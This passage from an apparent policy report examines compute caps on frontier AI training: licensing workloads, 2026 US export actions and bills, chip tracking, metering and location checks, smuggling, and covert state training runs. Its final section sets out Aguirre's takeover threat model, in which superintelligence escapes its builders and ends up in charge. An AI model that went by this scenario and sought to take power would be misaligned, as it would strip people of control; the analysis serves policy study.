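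Heim and Koessler's position is partly compatible with this reply. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute if regulators could remove them once they proved unnecessary. They also say stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, and Aguirre's ban does begin at a hundred times the compute that triggers a report. But his cap is hard to remove. The maker of an enormous weather model that could do nothing else would have to wait for an international agreement, even though a national agency could have checked the model and approved it.

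The defender's reply is strongest for models much larger than any studied so far, where nobody knows what tests might miss. It is little help with models under the cap. If those can already attack well-defended networks, a regulator can use compute to choose which ones to examine, but needs some other basis for deciding whether a company may build or release them.

### How many models a regulator would have to handle

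Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models will exceed the American and European thresholds. They assume that the total compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, and that 30 to 40 per cent of it will go into training models for release. They divide that compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90 per cent of training compute.

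| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The median forecast averages about 37 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP, with fewer at first and more later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends further into the future and projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528.

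These counts could understate a licensing agency's work. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it as one model because they share a pre-training run. A regulator might want a new safety case for each. Companies that modify other developers' models could also need approval. But some of the models will be available only in China, outside the jurisdiction of American and European regulators.

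Both forecasts also rely on outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of those estimates were too high. If so, fewer models than expected may cross 10^26 FLOP, but only because developers can now build very capable models with less compute. To examine those models, a regulator would have to lower the threshold, which would increase its workload again.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year, which a modest agency could probably handle. But the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, so models of a given size would eventually escape scrutiny even as better methods made them more dangerous.

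Under a hard cap, the largest lawful run would stop growing while chips kept getting cheaper. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, renting chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost roughly $700 million in 2024. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the same run would cost a little under $100 million after six years, and far more companies would apply to train models just below the limit.

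MIRI's draft treaty would create more work from the start, because it would require approval for training runs starting at 10^22 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, ten times that threshold, by May 2025.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In 2026 the United States began to control the release of AI models without passing a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share their most advanced models with the government for review. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

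Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It could not launch the model broadly until the administration approved the launch in July.

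The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but kept it secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers. He had made the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, where he warned that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's release to help its competitor. The think tank regularly criticises the administration, but commentators elsewhere reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary system of preapproval, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*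 called it the worst version of licensing because the government had acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

These events show that the American government can stop the release of a model within days. They are weaker evidence that it could enforce a cap on training. Export controls restrict what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so they offer no obvious way to stop a company from training a model at home and keeping it there. The controls could still hamper a company with foreign researchers, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export.

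A published cap would at least avoid the secrecy. Developers would know the limit before they bought chips, and a president could not easily apply it to one company and excuse another.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress has passed none of them.

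| Bill | Control over models | Who tests them |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government may block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary may block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

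By this account, none of the three sets a fixed compute cap. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies specify and obey limits on how fast AI abilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so CAISI could probably use this power to impose something like a cap. Its officials would still have to choose a limit, or approve one a company proposed, and defend it.

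Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. If training methods become three to six times more efficient each year, a given amount of compute would be five to fifteen times as effective by the time the main rules applied.

The FRONTIER Act uses a compute threshold only to determine which developers it covers. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the version introduced in July would let the new regulator raise that threshold by rule. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork, but a regulator would have to lower a cap meant to hold back a given level of ability.

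Advocates of strict rules have also asked Congress for measures other than a cap. In September a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate to demand binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), calls these the minimum and does not mention limits on compute. Aguirre's institute may still want a cap, but it evidently saw a better chance of winning standards and audits first.

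### Large firms and inexpert regulators

Critics of licensing argue that it protects the companies that already dominate an industry. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, warns that a licensing system can "calcify into a competitive moat that protects incumbents". A safety case costs a large company a trivial share of its budget, and its staff can help write the standards that newcomers must meet. OpenAI's open support for licensing a few years ago, noted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, did little to reduce this suspicion.

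A high threshold answers part of the objection, because a start-up that can't afford a run of 10^26 FLOP doesn't need a licence for one. Legislators can also exempt small companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Such an exemption would be risky in a licensing law, because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it has any revenue.

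A hard cap affects competition differently from a licence. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would restrain only companies rich enough to exceed it, while smaller rivals could keep catching up until they reached it too. MIRI's much lower cap would do more to entrench today's leaders, because they could keep selling existing models that no newcomer would be allowed to match.

The other common objection is that regulators don't understand the technology well enough to judge an application. Discussing proposed pre-release checks, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. But it points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Britain's AI Security Institute has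 already shown that a public body can build demanding tests and find abilities that matter to national security. Keeping enough skilled staff as the number of models rises will be harder, because the companies under review can pay them far more.

A cap requires less judgement from a regulator, because inspectors have to measure how much compute a run uses, not predict what a model will do. However, they can only measure the runs they know about, and a developer that intends to break the limit will not apply for a licence.

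## Counting and controlling AI chips

To find an unregistered training run, a regulator has to look for the chips. A finished model is a file that anyone can copy and send abroad in hours, but a run approaching Aguirre's cap takes tens of thousands of chips, which somebody has to make, ship, install and power. Enforcing a cap on people who ignore the law therefore depends on how well governments can track AI chips and control what the chips do.

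### A supply chain with few factories

Only a few companies design AI chips, chiefly Nvidia, AMD and Google. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and it depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only builder of the machines that etch the most advanced circuits. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to produce. In 2025 he wrote that AI hardware was a fairly small part of the business of most of these companies, with Nvidia the main exception, which suggested that they might tolerate controls. Spending on AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the companies have more to lose than they did then.

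New AI chips are fairly easy to count because so few factories make them, but a manufacturer doesn't always know who its customers are. Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The trail is harder to follow once chips leave the factory. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who has studied ways of checking where chips are. He explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is a chance to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the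 first export, a policy researcher says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS require a notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or sells a controlled chip. A register built from these notices would be as useful for enforcing a compute cap as for enforcing export controls, although a cap would also require it to include chips that never leave the country.

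### Checking where a chip is

Unlike uranium, a chip can contain its own security equipment. Many phones already start only with approved software, and owners can lock a stolen phone remotely. The phone's chip signs messages with a private key, a secret number that nobody is supposed to be able to read, and anyone who receives a message can check which chip signed it. Aguirre wants to use the same method to place AI chips under a governor, which would by default be the company that sold them. He lists five controls this would make possible.

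One is a location check. The governor sends a message to the chip from a server in a known place, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Aguirre's formula leaves out the return journey, so the radius it gives is twice as large as necessary.

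A chip within 1,500 km of a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within one millisecond to rule China out. Signals in cables travel about a third slower than light, and network equipment adds delay, so a chip that is where it should be could fail such a strict test. Several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's position.

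This method's main strength is that delay can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds it much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and judges that chip makers could add it cheaply through software alone. The method works only if the private key stays inside the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the approved location.

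### Limiting what a chip can do

A location check finds chips but doesn't restrict them. Aguirre's next control is a hardware-enforced list of the other chips each chip may connect to. Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, so these lists can limit how many chips work on one model. The lists have to divide the chips into closed groups, because a chip that belonged to two groups could pass data between them. Each group also needs a link to the outside world to receive data and send answers, and that link has to be too slow for training.

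Suppose the lists allow groups of 1,000 H100s, which together reach 10^18 FLOP/s. One group would need more than thirty years at full speed to perform 10^27 operations, so the lists alone would almost be enough to enforce Aguirre's cap. They would do little to enforce the cap of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, because the same group would reach it in under twelve days.

Connection lists can also impose a speed limit on inference, another of the five controls. A closed group of 100,000 H100s can't exceed Aguirre's inference cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, whatever software it runs. This limits the speed of the whole group but not the speed of any one AI system running on it. Aguirre mentions that "more sophisticated means" might do better but doesn't describe them.

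Metering is the most powerful control. The governor signs a permit for a chip to do a set amount of computing, and once the chip has done that much, it stops until the governor signs another. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a permit for 10^25 operations would last about three days. After a hundred permits the cluster has done 10^27 operations, the most Aguirre would allow for one model, but the meter doesn't show whether they were used for one model or fifty.

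Attested training would supply that information. As a model trains, the chips produce a cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used. The proof can contain a short fingerprint of the code instead of the code itself. Any change to the code would change the fingerprint, so an inspector who later saw the code could confirm that the developer had used that version. A valid proof for one model doesn't show that its developer trained no others. To check that, the governor also has to combine the proofs with metering and account for every operation the chips performed.

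### Whether to trust the chip or send an inspector

Aguirre believes the chips on sale in 2025 already contained the hardware for a first version of these controls. He points out that IBM and Intel sell processors with extra capacity that customers can pay to unlock later. Those locks are a weak precedent because they only have to deter businesses that want to stay on good terms with a supplier. A cap might have to stop a government that could spend months taking a chip apart in a laboratory.

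MIRI's draft treaty assumes that self-reports from current chips can't be trusted. Scher and colleagues argue that methods for checking a chip's work remotely are at an early stage, and owners could probably bypass them if inspectors didn't know where the chips were. An owner could decline to install the software update that added the controls.

The draft therefore relies on human inspectors, who would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to a declared site, register it and open it to inspection. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant controls will later allow less frequent inspections and more kinds of work.

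Owners of the largest data centres could presumably declare them without moving any chips, so the deadline would be hardest on smaller users. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities, hospitals and start-ups can afford. Some of these organisations would have to send their machines to a monitored site and use them remotely.

To find undeclared chips, governments would compare sales records with mandatory reports, look for unusual electricity use, reward whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, so governments would have to look for old chips as well as new ones, even though production is growing so fast that old chips will soon be a small share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding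 chips.

On-site inspection is a sounder basis for an agreement between rivals than the chip-based controls Aguirre describes. If a chip's security fails, the owner can falsify everything it reports, and the governor may never know. An inspector in the building can at least count the machines. But inspectors can't watch every calculation, so a treaty that allowed large-scale computing to continue would eventually need Aguirre's controls too.

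### What exists in 2026

In 2024 Onni Aarne and colleagues, writing for CNAS, estimated that secure controls on AI chips would take two to five years to develop, so they would be ready between 2026 and 2029. The clearest progress has been in tracking chips' location. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation article that supports tracking, Dorsey (2026) mentions a demonstration of timed location checks on Nvidia H100s.

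In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country the chips are in. The company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a former chip designer, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm the conversation.

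Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Only timed location checks and physical inspections met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results, because timed checks have serious limitations.

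Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters fit advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a timed location check or merely a periodic audit. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, and negotiators are considering adding it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

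In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's text does not require inspections to be random, so smugglers could prepare for them, and that it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the mechanisms. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the passages quoted from the bill support both points. The deadline could be shorter. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar describes checks that governments could introduce within about a year, and the department could start on some of them before Congress acts.

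Even a strict version of the act would provide only part of what a compute cap needs. It applies to exported chips, while most leading AI companies train their models in the United States. It also checks the location of chips but not their use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI with a capacity of about 300,000 H100s, so control of that compute passed to another AI developer although the chips stayed in place. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar point about a server in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

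Another of Foster's plans was closer to Aguirre's governor. In 2025 he told Reuters that he would introduce a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. Once a chip had started, its owner could run it indefinitely without further permission.

### How many chips there are to count

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100s' worth of this capacity was in operation, because the chips take months to install.

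| Organisation | Capacity at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google, including chips it rents to others | About 5 million |
| Meta, chips it owns | 2.3 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| World total sold | About 20 million |

Epoch AI thinks the five leading AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, after allowing for the many chips that Google and Meta use for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements people see. It describes its figures for individual developers as tentative. A regulator that watched only these five companies would therefore probably miss most AI compute. Much of the rest is in large data centres owned by cloud companies, which rent computing power to thousands of customers and know more about some of them than others.

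The count would also have to be extremely accurate. Running for a year, 80,000 H100s could exceed Aguirre's training cap, and that is only 0.4 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025. MIRI's cap could be exceeded in the same time with 80 H100s, or one in every 250,000 chips sold. Even an official register that was 99 per cent complete would leave 200,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

The total stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, as companies sold the equivalent of about 36,000 H100s a day. Epoch AI expected it to double or triple again in 2026, to the equivalent of between 40 and 60 million H100s. Registering new chips as they leave the factory is manageable even at this pace, because there are few factories and they already keep records. But every month that registration is delayed adds to the number of chips that inspectors must later find in the field.

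### How many chips go missing

Export controls are the best available test of how well governments can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers still brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. If each had roughly the capacity of an H100, together they provided about 2 per cent of all AI compute sold by then, and more than five times what a developer would need to exceed Aguirre's cap within a year.

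Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers use these to estimate how much remains hidden. The total would be twice the known amount if half of all smuggling goes undetected, and ten times the known amount if nine-tenths does.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Some go to universities, and others pass through Southeast Asia. The paper also examines who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny. Because these routes use ordinary trade, the shipments are hard to distinguish from millions of lawful ones.

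On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The company is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and the Justice Department is conducting its own investigation. If the world's largest AI chip company can't establish where a major customer's chips went, a regulator with only sales records would have little chance of doing so.

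Weak enforcement is part of the problem, since controls built into chips only help if officials act on the violations they detect. BIS has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. American officials have hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but this can cover only a tiny share of the trade. Insiders also allege in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) that Commerce Department leaders impeded investigations into smuggled Nvidia chips.

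A treaty would be easier to enforce than export controls in some ways. China now has reason to welcome smuggled chips, but as a party to a treaty it would have to help find them, and American inspectors could visit Chinese data centres. Smugglers would also lose many customers, since a company that had to register its chips could not openly use stolen ones. But a cap has to account for chips everywhere, including those bought legally before the rules existed, while export controls only have to keep chips out of a few countries.

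On this evidence, governments could probably enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP against ordinary companies, which need huge data centres, have auditors and employees, and would lose their business if someone reported them. Governments could not yet be confident of enforcing it against a state willing to collect missing chips. No accounting system that exists today could enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because 80 missing chips would not show up in a count of 20 million.

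### Privacy and the power to switch computers off

Location checks intrude very little on privacy, because a reply time shows roughly how far away a chip is and nothing about its work. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a group that campaigns for AI safety, adds that companies would verify where their own chips were, so the government would not need to watch them directly. Metering reveals somewhat more, because the amount of computing a company does is a clue to its plans. Attested training could reveal much more, depending on how much of the code and data inspectors insist on seeing.

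The ability to turn chips off is a bigger worry than the information they disclose. Nvidia has campaigned against chip controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act requires none of these, and quotes a clause that says so. Aguirre's plan does require a kill switch, because its chips would stop working without a fresh permit.

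Whoever held the governor's key could shut down data centres used by hospitals, banks and armies, which increasingly depend on AI. A thief who copied the key could do the same, or issue unlimited permits and make the cap ineffective. Metering would create a larger "attack surface" (the places where an intruder might get into a system) than the Chip Security Act, which R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) already describes as building one.

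Aguirre suggests dividing the power to issue permits, so that a permit is valid only if a certain number of governors sign it. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign, neither could secretly let its own companies exceed the cap, but either could stop the other's data centres by refusing. If an international agency could also sign, and any two of the three signatures were enough, neither government could stop the other's data centres alone. The agency and one government could still do so together, and a major power seems unlikely to give foreigners that much control over computers its economy relies on. A treaty could reduce the danger by letting chips run existing models without a permit, but this would leave inference uncontrolled.

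A government could also use the draft treaty's inspectors, chip registers and centralised data centres to control its own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this, and propose to limit the danger by sharing control among several countries, defining the agency's powers narrowly and making its work transparent. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and conduct extensive surveillance. They also argue that superintelligence would be a far greater threat to freedom, since it might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument will mainly persuade people who think superintelligence is near, because others would be accepting a definite increase in state power to prevent something they consider unlikely.

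### Cheaper hardware and other suppliers

Chips also keep getting cheaper, which gives more computing power to people who are not inspected. If prices keep falling by 30 per cent a year, as Aguirre assumes, the capacity of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. A keen hobbyist could then afford a cluster the size of one that a small company has now.

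The draft treaty's restrictions on better AI chips would tend to slow the fall in prices, and they might well work while so few companies can make advanced chips. They would also hold back chips for weather forecasting, medical research and other uses unrelated to the danger.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips will remain a bottleneck. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". This is a good reason not to rely on chip controls alone, but it is too sweeping as an argument against a cap, since a control that stops most developers may still be worth having.

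Controls could also drive away the customers they are meant to cover, because many would rather buy a slightly slower Chinese chip that needs no permission than an American one that needs a foreign governor's approval. Aguirre's plan depends on every country that makes advanced chips imposing equally strict rules. Even then, a government whose own companies design and manufacture the chips is best placed to build a hidden way round the locks, so foreign inspectors would have to examine the factories as well as the data centres.

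## Whether caps would hold back a rival

The fifth premise in the case for caps is that a cap also binds rivals, or that others catch violations in time. How well this holds depends on the rival. A company under the same law is fairly easy to restrain, but a state that signs an agreement and cheats is much harder. A cap does little to restrain a state that refuses to sign, or people who have downloaded an openly released model.

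### Companies under the same law

An AI company may want to slow down but fear that its competitors won't. The companies can't easily agree to slow down together, because some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, as Amodei notes in his September essay. A legal cap gives every company the same limit without any private agreement.

A cap would end only the race to train the largest model. Companies would still compete to get more out of each operation and to run more agents, so AI abilities would keep rising under the cap.

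A company might also move abroad, though Aguirre's proposed pause would still cover it if it did business in the United States or used American-made chips. Taken literally, the chip rule would reach few foreign companies, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. But few large AI companies would give up their American customers.

Companies often cite foreign rivals as a reason not to be regulated at home. Aguirre considers much of this self-serving. He points out that Meta argued for protecting America's lead in AI by openly releasing its most powerful models, which would give those same rivals access to them.

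### States that sign and cheat

A government that secretly breaks an agreement needs a hidden cluster of chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which gives these training times:

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
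| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |

Sixteen chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, are too slow to matter much for training. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would exceed the treaty's training cap in three days. In ten months it could train a model with a hundred times as much compute as its rivals could lawfully use for any new model.

The same site would need eight years to break Aguirre's cap, so inspectors could safely miss it if dangerous abilities did not begin until 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that missing it would not be safe, because if 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, the site could train one in ten months without breaking the cap. The operator's only offence would be failing to register the run and obtain any licence the model needed.

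Many governments could afford such a site. The chips would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices and would make up one in every 2,000 sold by the end of that year. With servers and cooling, they would draw perhaps 14 megawatts. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis at 350 megawatts.

A government could also divide the chips among several places. Epoch AI describes how a company could spread one very large training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build much larger single sites first. A government trying to hide a training run would have more reason to spread it out. If it split 10,000 chips among a dozen sites, each would have about 830 chips and draw little more than a megawatt. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that single large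 data centres appeal to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to few owners. Newer training methods, which need much less communication between chips, could remove that advantage.

The longer a secret training run takes, the more likely others are to catch it in time. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding the hidden site. Over a ten-month run, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.9^10). If training methods become three times as efficient over the next year, an equally capable model will take a little over three months to train, and the chance falls below 30 per cent. In the simple game described at the start, a government does better by cheating once the chance of early detection is below one half. Inspectors would have some extra time while the government bought the chips and built the site, but cheating would still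 become more attractive each year as training methods improved.

In backslashN's LessWrong thread, another user concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that covert projects would be easier than one proposed agreement had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.2 would take more than 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods. If so, a site with 10,000 chips would need more than ten months.

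A government could also leave the agreement openly. Because MIRI's draft lets countries keep their chips, one that withdrew could start training at once. With 300,000 H100s, roughly the capacity of Colossus 1, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months. If countries had instead dismantled their chips and chip factories, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more. They hope good verification and a firm response would be enough to stop a country that withdrew. They acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between tolerating it and leaving the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.

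### States that do not sign

A cap does not legally bind a country that stays outside the agreement. Members can refuse to sell it chips, but the chips it already has will keep working. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could persuade nearly every other country to join, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure. Under their proposal, members would respond to a country that continued its AI work anyway with diplomacy and sanctions first, and might then escalate to other ways of disrupting that work.

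Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to match the best existing models, and they say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take. In September Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety research. By his measure, the six months gained from a lone American pause would be too short, though a pact with China might provide just enough time.

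The first estimate still looks about right in late 2026. Parrack, writing for Forethought, describes the American lead as a matter of months in research and about ninefold in AI compute. The compute lead limits how many large models China can train and how many agents it can run, but it wouldn't keep China below Aguirre's cap. If China had the equivalent of only a million H100s, or 5 per cent of the capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in ten months with a tenth of those chips.

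Chinese developers don't seem to have trained a model with as much compute as the cap allows. Training Kimi K2 took about a three-hundredth of that amount, and if training runs grew fourfold a year from there, they would reach the cap in about four years. But if the Chinese government wanted a larger model, it could get there much sooner by giving one developer enough chips.

The estimate of a couple of years for everyone else may be too long. With a few hundred million dollars, a country outside the pact could buy enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, if someone would sell them. The country would have more trouble getting the training methods, which the leading companies keep secret, but open models and published research would give it a good start.

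### A pause that depends on others

The pause Aguirre proposes for the United States could end if other countries refused to join, so the United States would risk losing only the time it spent waiting. But with a lead of about six months, it could not wait long, and a treaty on AI could easily take years to negotiate.

A pause on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would set the United States back less than the complete halt in MIRI's estimate. American companies could still improve their methods, train many models just below the limit and run more agents than anyone else. At first they might give up only one or two planned models. The United States could therefore pause for longer than six months before losing its lead, but for the same reason the pause would do less to slow AI down.

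The threat to resume also conflicts with Aguirre's reason for wanting the United States to stop, which is that AGI would escape everyone's control, including that of the country that built it. If Washington believed this, it would expect resuming to harm the United States too, so Beijing might not take the threat seriously. If Washington didn't believe it, the threat would be credible, but Washington would have little reason to pause. The offer would work best if the Chinese government feared American AI more than it wanted its own.

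In November Amodei still opposed any pause. By 7 December he was willing to support one, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). He also warned against the United States delaying alone. His condition protects the American lead, but the methods for verifying such a freeze don't fully exist yet. Aguirre's plan would start the pause while engineers were still developing those methods.

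### Whether governments would hold back in their own interest

Aguirre hopes to convince governments that they don't want AGI, rather than rely on a treaty to restrain those that badly want it. He argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to the state that built it. Officials who favour a race assume that AGI would obey that state and make it more powerful.

He considers four ways a race could end. The racers might stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to. One side might win, but only by preventing every other side from building AGI. Nuclear-armed governments that saw this coming would have a strong motive to sabotage training runs or attack chip factories. The racers might destroy one another's ability to continue, which would probably mean a catastrophic war. Or several might build superintelligence at about the same time, as fast and with as little control as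 possible.

In the last case, Aguirre expects the AI to end up in charge. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose whole staff works a hundred times faster than she does. He also compares people in command of superintelligence to a fern in command of General Motors. The company's rules might include the fern's wishes, but the fern could not understand or check what the company did. The Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China as surely as the American government would lose control of the United States. Aguirre calls the contest between the two countries "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first".

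This argument for restraint is strong if nobody can control superintelligence. If someone can, its owner would get the power that officials hope for, and Aguirre has to rely on the danger that rivals would go to war to prevent that. The danger might deter a cautious government, but it might also persuade a bolder one to hurry or to hide its project better.

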